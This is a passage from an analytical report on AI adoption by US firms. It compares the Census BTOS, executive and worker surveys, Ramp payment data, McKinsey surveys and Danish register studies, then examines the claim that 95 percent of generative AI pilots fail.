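| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 22.9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 34.2 |

Counting employees instead of firms raises the BTOS rate from about 23 to about 34 percent. That is still less than half of the SBU's 78 percent, even though the BTOS data are almost a year newer and AI use grew in the meantime.

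The method understates the true employment-weighted rate because it treats firms with 300 and 300,000 employees alike. Census Bureau researchers can weight each firm by its own size, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the resulting rate at 32 percent for the winter of 2025–26. The rate for all firms with 250 or more employees was around 30 percent in early 2026, so no weighting of the four size classes could have produced 32. Adoption must keep rising with size inside the top class, and the same paper reports rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. If the Bureau's ratio of 32 to 18 still held in October 2026, the employment-weighted rate would have been about 41 percent.

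Weighting by employment raises the Census figure for late 2025 from 18 to 32 percent. This narrows its 60-percentage-point gap with the SBU figure by 14 points.

An even higher rate among big companies could not close the gap either. If every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and the other three size classes kept their rates from the table, the total would be just under 68 percent. Executives at smaller firms must therefore also be reporting more AI use than BTOS respondents do.

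The SBU's unweighted results, which count every firm in the sample equally, show a similar pattern, with 69.4 percent of firms using AI and 46.4 percent using LLMs. The sample contains a much larger share of large firms than the economy does. Firms with fewer than 50 employees gave 38.2 percent of the replies, the next two size classes gave 14.9 and 19.5 percent, and firms with 250 or more gave 27.4 percent. Applying the October 2026 BTOS rates to that mix of sizes would put AI use at about 30 percent. Firms of similar size are therefore more than twice as likely to count as AI users when an executive answers the SBU as they are in the BTOS. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and similarly found that around 70 percent of the firms used AI.

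### Wording, and how much use it takes to say yes

Part of the remaining gap comes from the list of technologies. An executive who sees "robotics" or "image processing using machine learning" on a list may recall a system they would not have thought of when answering the single BTOS question, which gives only a few examples. The BTOS covers such systems too in principle, but if its respondents think mainly of chatbots when they read "artificial intelligence", the fair comparison is with the SBU's 54 percent for LLMs. That comparison reduces the gap left after weighting from 46 points to 22.

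European data can also be used to estimate the effect of wording. European statistical offices ask firms with ten or more employees whether they use any of eight named AI technologies, and for what purposes. Bick and co-authors, in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), found that about five times as many European firms use AI for any business purpose as use it in production. They applied that ratio to the roughly 7 percent of American firms that reported using AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, and predicted that 34 percent were using it for some purpose. This 34 percent counts firms equally, so it matches the reweighted figure above only by coincidence. After the rewording of November 2025, the measured rate was 17 percent.

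The narrow wording missed a lot of AI use, as they had argued, but only half of what they predicted appeared. Had they started from the October 2025 production rate of 10 percent, they would have predicted 45.4 percent and missed by more. Leaving out American firms with fewer than ten employees makes little difference. They suspect the list of technologies explains the rest, because special BTOS supplements with more detailed questions have also found higher rates.

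That is plausible, but the prediction assumes that a relationship among European countries, where production use averages about 4 percent, also holds in the United States, where the rate is more than twice as high. A fivefold ratio cannot hold everywhere, since it would put every firm in a country above the threshold once production use reached 20 percent. The St. Louis Fed authors nevertheless call the disconnect between American workers and firms mostly illusory. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that researchers who read the old 5 to 7 percent as proof of slow diffusion through firms were relying heavily on one narrow phrase.

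The standard that respondents apply probably matters as much as the list. If a company has 250 employees and each independently has a 2 percent chance of using AI at work, the chance that nobody uses it is 0.98^250, or less than 1 percent. The actual share of workers who use generative AI is more than 40 percent. Some employers block the tools, and choices within an office are not independent, but nearly every large company must have employees who use AI for some part of the business. If BTOS respondents knew about all of this use and took "any of its business functions" literally, nearly every large firm would answer yes, whereas 40.7 percent did in October 2026.

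Most respondents at large companies must therefore either not know that their colleagues use AI or think that this use does not count. Allen raises the second possibility. The Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and firms may still understand it that way after the change of wording. If so, the BTOS rate for large firms is closer to a measure of adoption by the company itself, which is more relevant to deployment friction than employees' own use of AI.

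### What the respondent knows and wants to report

Between 10 and 11 percent of BTOS respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025. Allen concludes that respondents' lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause of the gap, citing earlier Census research in which most respondents who lacked the information said so. Counting every "do not know" respondent as a user would still leave a wide gap. If their share were the same when weighted by employment, the Bureau's 32 percent would rise to about 43 percent. But this adjustment misses respondents who don't realize they lack the information, such as a payroll manager who may answer no in good faith because they have never seen a colleague use a chatbot.

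Senior executives know more about what the company has bought, and Yotzov and colleagues think they are best placed to report on it. But more than two thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* regularly use AI themselves, and in Gallup's panel, use rises with seniority. An executive who uses AI every week can answer yes for the firm without investigating further.

Executives may also feel pressure to say that their company uses AI. Allen suggests that the pressure once ran the other way. Soon after ChatGPT's release, companies worried about leaks of confidential data, and admitting to AI use could look careless. More recently, leaders have had reason to present AI use as proof of efficiency. Yotzov and colleagues found that senior leaders expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do, which is consistent with this pressure but could also reflect sincere optimism. Nobody has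 measured how much the pressure adds to the 78 percent. It may add little, since the calculation for a company of 250 suggests that a truthful executive who counted every employee's chatbot use would nearly always answer yes.

### Workers who use AI where the firm reports none

The worker and business surveys can be checked against each other in one way. Everyone who uses AI at work belongs to a workplace where somebody uses it, so the share of workers at such workplaces must be at least as large as the share of workers who use AI at work. The two shares are equal only if everyone at those workplaces uses AI.

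In late 2025, 41 percent of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs, but firms that reported using AI in the BTOS employed only 32 percent of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used AI, another 9 percent of workers would have been using it at firms that did not report it. If half of them used it, which is closer to what the worker surveys suggest, those firms would account for 16 of the 41 points, leaving 25 for workplaces that reported no AI use. These estimates are rough because the RPS also covers groups that the BTOS leaves out, such as government employees and people who work for themselves, but those groups would have to use AI at extraordinary rates to account for the whole difference.

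The Census Bureau also asked firms directly about their workers' use of AI, in a supplement to the BTOS that ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and drew about 117,000 responses. Twenty-three percent of firms, accounting for 41 percent of employment, said their workers used AI for their tasks. The RPS figure is also 41 percent, but it counts only workers who use AI, while the BTOS figure counts everyone employed at those firms. Both could be accurate only if practically every employee of those firms used AI and practically nobody else did. Firms seem to underreport their workers' use even when asked about it directly.

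The supplement does show how often the two kinds of use go together within the same firm. TinyFish's *AI diffusion through two channels*, a software company's article about the Census paper, gives these shares of all firms:

| | Workers use AI for tasks | No worker use reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reports using AI** | 14.4% | 2.5% |
| **Firm does not report using AI** | 6.8% | Most of the rest |

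Among firms whose workers use AI, about a third do not report using it as a business. The 6.8 percent does not measure secret use, because the same respondent answered both questions and so knew about these workers. The question about the firm covers two weeks, while the question about its workers covers six months. A shop whose owner last asked a chatbot for a product description in October would fall into this group in December. Other respondents may regard a chatbot on an employee's own account as the employee's tool and not the company's.

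The supplement misses any AI use that the employer doesn't know about. According to Allen, surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 found a fair amount of such use. Allen doubts that it is still a major cause of the differences between surveys, because executives now report such high rates of AI use. Those rates are good reason to think that executives know about it, but weak evidence that BTOS respondents do, since their reports imply that many workers who use AI work for firms that don't.

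The opposite case, in which the firm uses AI but no worker does, makes up only 2.5 percent of firms. A website can sort customer queries, or a payment system can screen for fraud, without any employee operating the AI. Workers may also use AI without knowing it, and the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties of measurement. A dispatcher whose routing software uses machine learning would correctly report no generative AI use to the RPS, but the company could truthfully report AI use to the Census Bureau.

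### Payment records

Payment records don't depend on what respondents know or choose to say. The best known come from Ramp (2026), a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Its AI Index, which covers more than 85,000 firms, measures the share of its customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month. In September 2026 this share was 55.9 percent, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Ramp identifies the purchases from seller names and the line items on receipts and bills.

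Ramp was right that the old wording of the BTOS question led the Census Bureau to undercount AI adoption, but the wording cannot have been the main reason for the difference between the Census rate and Ramp's index. Ramp blamed the wording when it began publishing the index, writing that the government was "vastly underreporting AI adoption". It repeated the argument in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, when its index was at 46.6 percent. The new wording raised the Census rate only to about 17 percent.

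A better explanation is that Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that firms that choose its AI-oriented platform are more likely to buy AI anyway. Adoption rates by firm size support this explanation. In September 2026, half of Ramp's small customers paid for AI, as did 62.5 percent of medium-sized customers and 65.7 percent of large ones. The BTOS counts free tools as well, yet its rates were only about 23 percent for firms with fewer than 50 employees and 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more.

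Bank records suggest that paying for AI is much less common among small firms in general. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* tracks small firms' payments for AI services. The 2025 cohort took six months to reach 10 percent adoption, and an earlier cohort took more than six years. The bank counts a firm as an adopter permanently after its first payment, which is more generous than Ramp's monthly count. Survey wording and reluctant respondents don't affect these figures, so the contrast with Ramp's 50 percent is good evidence that Ramp's customers are a selected group.

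Ramp's index also misses some AI use among its own customers, because free tools and employees' personal accounts leave no company payment. It leaves out AI features built into other software as well, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI products are hard to identify in the payment data. If the same problem affects the index, the gap is serious, since many large companies get their AI through an existing Microsoft or Google contract. The index can also overstate use, because a payment does not establish that anyone is actively using the product, as the investor Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026).

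The index is more useful for following the same kind of customer over time, although its mix of customers also changes. Ramp described a sample of over 30,000 businesses in 2025 and now describes one of more than 85,000. If the newer customers differ from the earlier ones, the index will move even if no firm changes its behaviour. Ramp also sells software for managing AI spending and profits from attention to the subject. This is a reason to be wary when it presents its customers as "U.S. businesses", though not a reason to distrust the transactions.

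Ramp's data and the surveys rank industries similarly at the top and bottom. In Ramp's data, information leads at 79.9 percent, followed by finance at 73.7 percent, and accommodation and food is last at 33.0 percent. Manufacturing ranks third of Ramp's seven sectors, at 60.9 percent, but falls in the lower half of the BTOS. The manufacturers that use Ramp are presumably not representative of American manufacturers.

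### McKinsey's nine in ten

The highest commonly used adoption figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants in 97 countries.

The respondents are mostly senior. Of the 1,490 who use AI in their own work and answered a question about its effects on them, 654 held C-level posts, such as chief executive or chief financial officer, and another 424 were executives or senior managers. Many respondents also work for very large companies, and 36 percent said their organisation had more than a billion dollars in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP, which keeps countries with many respondents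 from dominating the result but does not correct for company size or for who chose to take part.

Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* reports that a common explanation for the gap between the McKinsey and Census figures is that the Census Bureau surveyed a representative sample with few large firms, while McKinsey used a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach) with too many large corporations. Firm size explains only part of the gap, since the BTOS supplement found adoption rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large American firms in the three leading sectors, still about 30 points below McKinsey's.

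Surveys of small businesses can also produce high rates. Brookings cites a 2025 US Chamber of Commerce report in which 58 percent of small businesses said they used generative AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Large company size cannot explain that result. Who agrees to take part and how the question prompts them probably matter more. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, gave its participants a long questionnaire on the subject, and people whose companies do nothing with AI had little reason to finish it.

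McKinsey's figure also has little room left to rise, because almost all respondents already report AI use. It went from 88 percent in 2025 to 89 percent in 2026, while the BTOS rate for large American firms rose by about ten percentage points within 2026. The small increase in McKinsey's figure is therefore not a sign that adoption has stalled.

### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Best available figure |
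|---|---|
| What share of US employers report using AI? | BTOS: 25.0% in autumn 2026 |
| What share of workers have an employer that reports using AI? | BTOS weighted by employment: 32% in winter 2025–26 |
| What share of workers use generative AI for their jobs? | RPS: 45% in May 2026 |
| What share of workers have an employer whose executives know of some AI use? | SBU: 78% in November 2025, or 54% for LLMs |
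| Are more of Ramp's customers paying for AI? | Ramp AI Index: 55.9% in September 2026, up from about 44% a year earlier |
| What do managers who answer McKinsey's survey say about their organisations? | McKinsey: nearly nine in ten in mid-2026 |

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses and the RPS for the share of workers, and both choices seem right. Allen also treats the SBU figure as a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. It is one for tools that employers provide, but a worker with a phone and a free account has access regardless of what the employer decides.

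The SBU figure for LLMs is not a reliable upper bound even on use. If all the workers who used generative AI in November 2025 had been at firms whose executives reported LLMs, about three quarters of the employees at those firms (41 of every 54) would have had to be users. In the RPS data for August 2025 to May 2026, only 16 percent of occupations had usage rates above 70 percent. Some of the workers who used generative AI were therefore almost certainly at firms whose executives had reported no LLMs.

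Subtracting the BTOS rate from the RPS rate does not show how far companies lag behind their own staff, because the BTOS measures use by firms over two weeks, while the RPS measures use by workers over no set period. The Bureau's supplement is a better starting point because the same respondent reported on both the firm and its workers. In 6.8 percent of firms, workers used AI for their tasks but the business did not report using it. Differences in the reporting period inflate that number, and worker use that the respondent didn't know about lowers it. Even a correct number would not measure deployment friction by itself, since a firm may have no profitable use for AI beyond what its employees already do with a chatbot.

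## Measuring how deeply firms use AI

An insurer that runs every claim through AI can truthfully answer yes to the Census Bureau's question about AI use, and so can a plumber who asked a chatbot for a slogan last week. The forecasts of economic effect depend on how many firms use AI as heavily as the insurer does.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of studies of AI in organisations, shows that most of them record only whether a firm uses AI. The others measure functions, tasks, hours, changed procedures, or effects on output and jobs. The measures later in that list are closer to what the forecasts concern, but they are harder for respondents to report accurately.

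The largest American source on how deeply firms use AI is the BTOS supplement of winter 2025–26, which Kathryn Bonney and five co-authors analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Many of the supplement's questions apply only to firms that use AI, about 18 percent of the total, so a large percentage of them can still be a small share of all firms.

### Business functions

The supplement covered 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, customer service and research, according to the Census Bureau. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent of these firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and IT at 41 percent. Production, distribution and sourcing came last. A furniture maker that uses AI to write advertisements but not to build chairs would be a fairly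 typical adopter.

Counting functions has two weaknesses. A firm with three employees may not have more than three functions, so the 57 percent partly reflects how small most American firms are. "Production" is also a clearer category for a factory than for an advertising agency. An agency that drafts its clients' advertisements with AI is using it to make what it sells, but the person filling in the form might well tick "sales and marketing". The low ranking of production therefore probably understates how much service firms use AI in production.

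In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents said their organisations used AI in three or more functions, up from 51 percent a year earlier. This category overlaps with the Census category of three or fewer, because both include firms with exactly three. Tinkoff and colleagues also asked how far each organisation had progressed with AI. Among respondents whose organisations used it, 44 percent said they were scaling it across the enterprise (up from 38 percent in 2025), 34 percent were running pilots and 22 percent were experimenting. Since 89 percent of all respondents reported AI use, about 39 percent of the full sample were scaling it.

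Respondents judge for themselves whether they are "scaling" AI, and they seem to apply the word loosely. When McKinsey asked about particular tools, 47 percent of the full sample said they were scaling chatbots, a larger share than said they were scaling AI at all. Only about two in ten said they were scaling agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a job on their own. A company can give every employee a chatbot account by signing a contract and announcing it, without changing any of its procedures.

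The British statistics office, the ONS, has had the same difficulty. It looked at which AI technologies businesses use, but called this an imperfect proxy for intensity of use. In 2026 it added questions on the extent of use and the share of employees who use AI.

### Tasks

About 21 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that their employees had used generative AI for work in the previous six months. Of those firms, 85 percent reported using it for writing or editing, 50 percent for finding information or technical help and 47 percent for analysing documents. Sixty-five percent of them used it for only three or fewer kinds of task.

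Workers can describe their own tasks better than a manager can. In the RPS, Bick and colleagues identify each worker's occupation and show the worker its ten most important tasks, taken from the Labor Department's occupational database. The worker marks the tasks that he or she performs, then those that generative AI regularly helps with. This gives an adoption rate for every task among the workers who do it. These rates enter a simple formula for the effect of AI on productivity:

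productivity gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

Here ωₜ is task t's share of the economy's work, aₜ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and gₜ is the productivity gain for those users. Suppose AI can help with half of all work, 30 percent of the workers who do that work use AI for it, and it makes them 20 percent more productive. The total gain is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3 percent. The formula does not include the usual headline figure, which is the share of workers who use AI for anything.

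Bick and colleagues pooled four survey rounds from August 2025 to May 2026 and described adoption as "widespread but shallow". For two in five tasks, more than 20 percent of the workers who perform the task used generative AI for it. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks had a rate above 50 percent. The highest rate was 61.3 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. No worker in the sample used generative AI for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients.

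An occupation can have a much higher AI adoption rate than any of its tasks, because a worker who uses AI for one task counts as a user. If a worker has an independent 30 percent chance of using AI for each of five tasks, the chance of using it for at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Workers' actual choices are far from independent. The task alone explains about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, but adding the worker's identity raises this to 44 percent. Two people doing the same work often differ more in their use of AI than one person does across quite different tasks.

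Experience may explain part of this. Workers perform 4.7 tasks on average, and current users who had already used generative AI six months earlier applied it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Early users may simply be more enthusiastic, but Bick and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given task if their other tasks were ones for which most people use it. If this reflects learning, use will deepen even if models don't improve. That interpretation assumes, however, that enthusiastic users aren't more likely to choose such jobs within a broad occupation.

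A worker who uses AI for a task may still do nearly all of it themselves. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks. Among workers who perform each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing systems or software. AI did most or all of the task for 10 percent of those who design systems or software, and for fewer than 7 percent of those who perform each of the other nine tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37 percent of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 percent of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

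Usage logs show a similar pattern. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* describes Google's analysis of nearly 15 million interactions with its Gemini model in April 2026. Activity appeared in 68 percent of the occupations Google examined, but in the median occupation with any use, activity passed Google's threshold for only 21 percent of the listed tasks. Google left out its main products for companies, so the logs are weakest as evidence about firms' own deployments. Chat logs also rarely reveal the user's job. An economist who asks for help with a dataset may be doing research, but a classifier is likely to label the request as data analysis.

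### Hours

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al.) found that the executives it surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. If that average counts the nearly one third who don't use AI as zero, those who do use it average a little over two hours.

In the RPS, a survey of American workers, average weekly hours of use among those who use generative AI at work stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, while the share of workers using it rose. Total hours therefore grew roughly in line with the number of users. But new users probably start with only a few minutes of use, which pulls the average down, so earlier users may have increased their hours enough to offset this.

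Records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, support that reading for some firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined these records through March 2026 and found that use grew both because new firms signed up and because existing customers used it more intensively. All the paper's authors are affiliated with OpenAI. Firms that buy an enterprise product have also already decided to take AI seriously, so the growth in their use cannot be taken as typical of employers.

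The time people spend actively using AI is also becoming a worse measure of how deeply they use it. Suppose a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and then leaves it to work for an afternoon, while a colleague chats with AI for an hour. The programmer has used AI more deeply but would report less time.

### Changed procedures

A firm that has built its work around AI should be able to name something it now does differently. In the supplement, 51.5 percent of AI-using firms nationally chose "none of the above" when asked whether they had used AI to replace, supplement or add to what employees do, according to the NC Department of Commerce. In North Carolina, where results closely track the national ones, most AI-using businesses had also made no operational changes in order to use AI. Those that had made changes mostly wrote new workflows or trained current staff.

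This matters for the supplement's most quoted result, that 66 percent of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, meaning that it helps employees with their work without taking any of it over. The figure covers only firms that reported some effect on worker tasks, as TechInformed says, although the abstract's wording seems to include all firms that use AI. It can't include them all, because 51.5 percent reported no effect on tasks, which leaves at most 48.5 percent that could have reported augmentation. Two thirds of 48.5 percent is about 32 percent of AI users, a smaller group than the firms that reported no effect.

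Replacement is rarer. Of all AI-using firms, 10.1 percent had replaced an employee's task with AI, while 16.1 percent had replaced existing software or equipment. Among the firms that had replaced employee tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number of tasks, according to a poster accompanying *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Other surveys find more reorganisation, chiefly among larger or more committed firms. McKinsey identifies 92 respondents as "high performers" because they attribute at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them reported a fundamental redesign of workflows, against one quarter of the other 1,429 respondents whose organisations use AI. Combining the two groups gives about 28 percent. McKinsey used the redesign of workflows to explain good results, but a single survey cannot show which came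 first. Liberty Street Economics reports that, in the New York Fed's regional survey, just over a third of service firms that use AI and more than a fifth of manufacturers that use AI had retrained workers because of it, though retraining can range from a short talk to a new job description.

### What executives notice and expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives in their four countries how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. More than 90 percent reported no effect on their firm's employment, and 89 percent reported none on its labour productivity, defined as sales per employee. If those percentages include the 31 percent of firms that did not use AI, then at most 16 percent of AI-using firms (11 of every 69) had noticed a change in productivity.

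"No effect" here has to mean no effect large enough to notice. Sales per employee move by several percent in an ordinary year as prices and demand change, so few executives could pick out a 1 percent contribution from AI. The result does rule out gains as large as 20 percent at most firms, because executives would presumably notice them.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years, increase output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent, or about three quarters of a point a year. Yotzov and colleagues rightly call gains of this size a sizable improvement on rich countries' recent record. American employees, who answered the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

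Such expectations are probably too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at AI-using organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. The same pattern held among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 80 percent said that it made them more productive. But only 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though more organisations had reached the scaling stage.

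### Pay and hours in Denmark

Self-reports can be wrong in either direction, so official records are valuable. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of Danish workers to government registers of their monthly earnings, hours and occupations. The latest survey, from late 2024, has answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. It covers 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and office clerks.

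They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in adopters' earnings since before ChatGPT's launch and subtracts the change for comparable workers who did not adopt. If earnings rose by 8 percent in both groups, the estimated effect is zero. The estimates for earnings, hours and wages all centred on zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2 percent. Daily users and workers at firms that encouraged chatbots and paid for training also showed no effect. Employers that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss people differently from those that did not.

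The work had changed more than the pay. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers in these occupations had used one for work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied their own chatbot and offered training, the figures were 93 and 28 percent. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with such an initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output or drafting rules for its use, compared with 8 percent at workplaces without one. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

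An earlier version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of 3 percent and ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent. The 2026 update has a looser bound and puts more weight on reorganised work, but the central result is unchanged. That result is weak evidence about productivity. The study would have detected a 3 percent gain if employers had passed it on in full as higher pay, but if they had passed on only half, the 1.5 percent rise would lie within the update's margin of error.

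Because the method compares adopters with non-adopters, it also misses any effect that reaches both, as would happen if AI lowered the price of all translation work. The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the more capable agents that firms have installed since. They are still among the best evidence on the first two years of chatbots, because Danish firms can hire and fire about as freely as American ones and Denmark's registers are far better. If heavy use had quickly changed how much labour firms wanted, the change should have been visible in Denmark.

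### Breadth, performance and jobs in the Census data

Bonney and her co-authors also ran regressions on the supplement and found that firms that used AI in more business functions, for more worker tasks and with more investment in operational changes tended to report better commercial performance. Those that used AI in more functions and invested more were also more likely to report that employment had fallen. The number of worker tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the regressions controlled for the other two measures.

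We would expect this pattern if deep use has effects and shallow use does not, but it is only a correlation, and the paper disclaims any causal interpretation. Performance may drive adoption, because thriving firms have money to spend on AI. A firm cutting costs may adopt AI and dismiss staff as parts of one plan, and would have dismissed them anyway. Well-run firms may also be better at both making sales and adopting AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same firms from before they deepened their use, preferably where something unrelated to performance prompted some of them to do so.

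The employment result also rests on few cases. About 5 percent of AI-using firms reported any change in employment due to AI, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. If about 18 percent of the 117,000 responding firms use AI and 2 percent of those report fewer jobs, roughly 400 firms reported a decrease. McKinsey's 14 percent is much higher, but its respondents work for far larger organisations. A company with 1,000 employees can cut 3 percent of its jobs, but a firm with four employees has to cut at least 25 percent if it cuts any.

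### A funnel for 100 American firms

The next table restates the supplement's answers per 100 firms with employees in the winter of 2025–26, to make their size easier to judge.

| Firms that | Per 100 firms | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in a business function in the past two weeks | 18 | 17.9% of all firms |
| Reported some effect of AI on tasks | 9 | 48.5% of AI users |
| Applied AI in four or more functions | 8 | 43% of AI users |
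| Replaced software or equipment with AI | 3 | 16.1% of AI users |
| Replaced at least one employee task with AI | 2 | 10.1% of AI users |
| Replaced more than a small number of employee tasks | at most 0.5 | 29% of firms that replaced a task |
| Had fewer employees because of AI | 0.4 | 2% of AI users |

The rows overlap, since a firm that replaced a task may also have replaced software. The first row covers two weeks, while the questions on tasks and jobs cover six months, so the first row misses some firms that used AI earlier in those six months. Including every firm where either the business or its workers used AI would raise the starting figure to about 24 firms in 100. Even then, only 2.4 in 100 would have replaced an employee task. Adoption has since grown, reaching 25 percent in the autumn of 2026. If the same share of AI-using firms replaced a task, that would be about 2.5 firms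 in 100.

Workers report far more replacement than this. In the Epoch AI survey, 20 percent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Both figures can be right, because the funnel counts firms and the survey counts workers, and whoever answers for a large company may not know that an analyst no longer sends spreadsheets to a junior colleague. The Census question also covered only tasks previously done by employees, which leaves out contractors, and only the last six months. The funnel fairly describes how many firms have knowingly replaced tasks, but it probably understates how much work has shifted to AI.

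### Where use is deep

AI can have very large effects at a few firms even when average use is shallow. If 11 percent of firms became 10 percent more productive and the rest did not change, about nine in ten executives would correctly report no effect, but productivity across equally sized firms would rise by 1.1 percent. The funnel is even less sensitive to concentration among large firms, because its rates count every firm equally, regardless of size.

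Software is the clearest example of deep use. In the RPS, 78.8 percent of software developers used generative AI at work, and about 60 percent of workers who design integrated computer systems used it for that task. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling coding agents, rising to 31 percent at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Nearly a third of those at AI-using organisations said they had decided against buying a software product because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Such decisions are better evidence of deep use than a count of users because they change what a firm buys.

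Some firms use AI more deeply than the average surveyed firm. Stevens found Ramp customers that shifted spending from labour to AI, with an implied cost saving of 20 to 25 times, though he warned that substitution at individual firms does not show that total demand for labour is falling. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers differed widely in how quickly they adopted it, how broadly they used it and what they used it for.

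Yudkowsky allowed for deep use among developers as an exception, so it counts little against the friction forecast. Deep use elsewhere would count more, and there is some evidence of it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) grades large listed American companies by depth of adoption and compares their net profit margins from 2016 to 2025. After adjustment for sector and year, companies at the intermediate levels did no better than those with minimal adoption. Companies with deep integration had margins that were 15 percent higher outside the technology sector but only 2.6 percent higher within it. The study explains this pattern with a J-curve in profits.

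These figures would also appear if unusually profitable companies were the ones that could afford to integrate AI deeply. Deep adopters' margin advantage is nearly six times as large outside technology as inside it. That is surprising if AI is the cause, since technology companies have the most staff who know how to use it. It is easier to explain if the few deep adopters in other sectors were already exceptional companies.

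## Judging reports that most AI pilots fail

A firm that wants to use AI more deeply usually starts with a pilot, a limited trial of one tool on one kind of work. People who think deployment friction is high often cite the claim that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from Project NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. But the report's own numbers imply that, among organisations that ran a pilot, about 75 percent failed with specialised tools and about 20 percent with general chatbots.

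### Where the 95 percent comes from

Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They call the resulting rates "directionally accurate" because the rates are based on what individuals said rather than on company records.

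The researchers tracked general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, separately from task-specific tools, which a firm or its supplier builds for a particular job, such as analysing contracts.

| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated the tools | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |
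| Success rate among those that ran a pilot | 80% | 25% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. The 95 percent is every organisation outside the 5 percent in the right-hand column. Out of 100 organisations, 40 never investigated a task-specific tool, 40 investigated one but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot without success and 5 succeeded. So 80 of the 95 "failures" never ran a pilot. The failure rate is 92 percent (55 of 60) among organisations that investigated a tool, and 75 percent (15 of 20) among those that ran a pilot.

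At different points in the report, Challapally and colleagues use the 5 percent figure for organisations that get any return, pilots that extract millions in value, and custom tools that reach production. They also say that 95 percent of organisations get "zero return", which treats the 40 percent that successfully introduced chatbots as having gained nothing. They reason that chatbots mainly make individuals more productive and do little for profits.

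Elsewhere, the report gives a deployment rate of about 67 percent for tools developed with outside partners and about 33 percent for tools built in-house. The combined rate must fall between those figures, so "deployment" here must be an easier standard than the one behind the 5 percent figure.

That standard was demanding. A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives had said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saves 30 clerks ten minutes a day could be in routine use and still not have a "marked" effect. The methods appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and adds that the team measured returns six months after the pilot.

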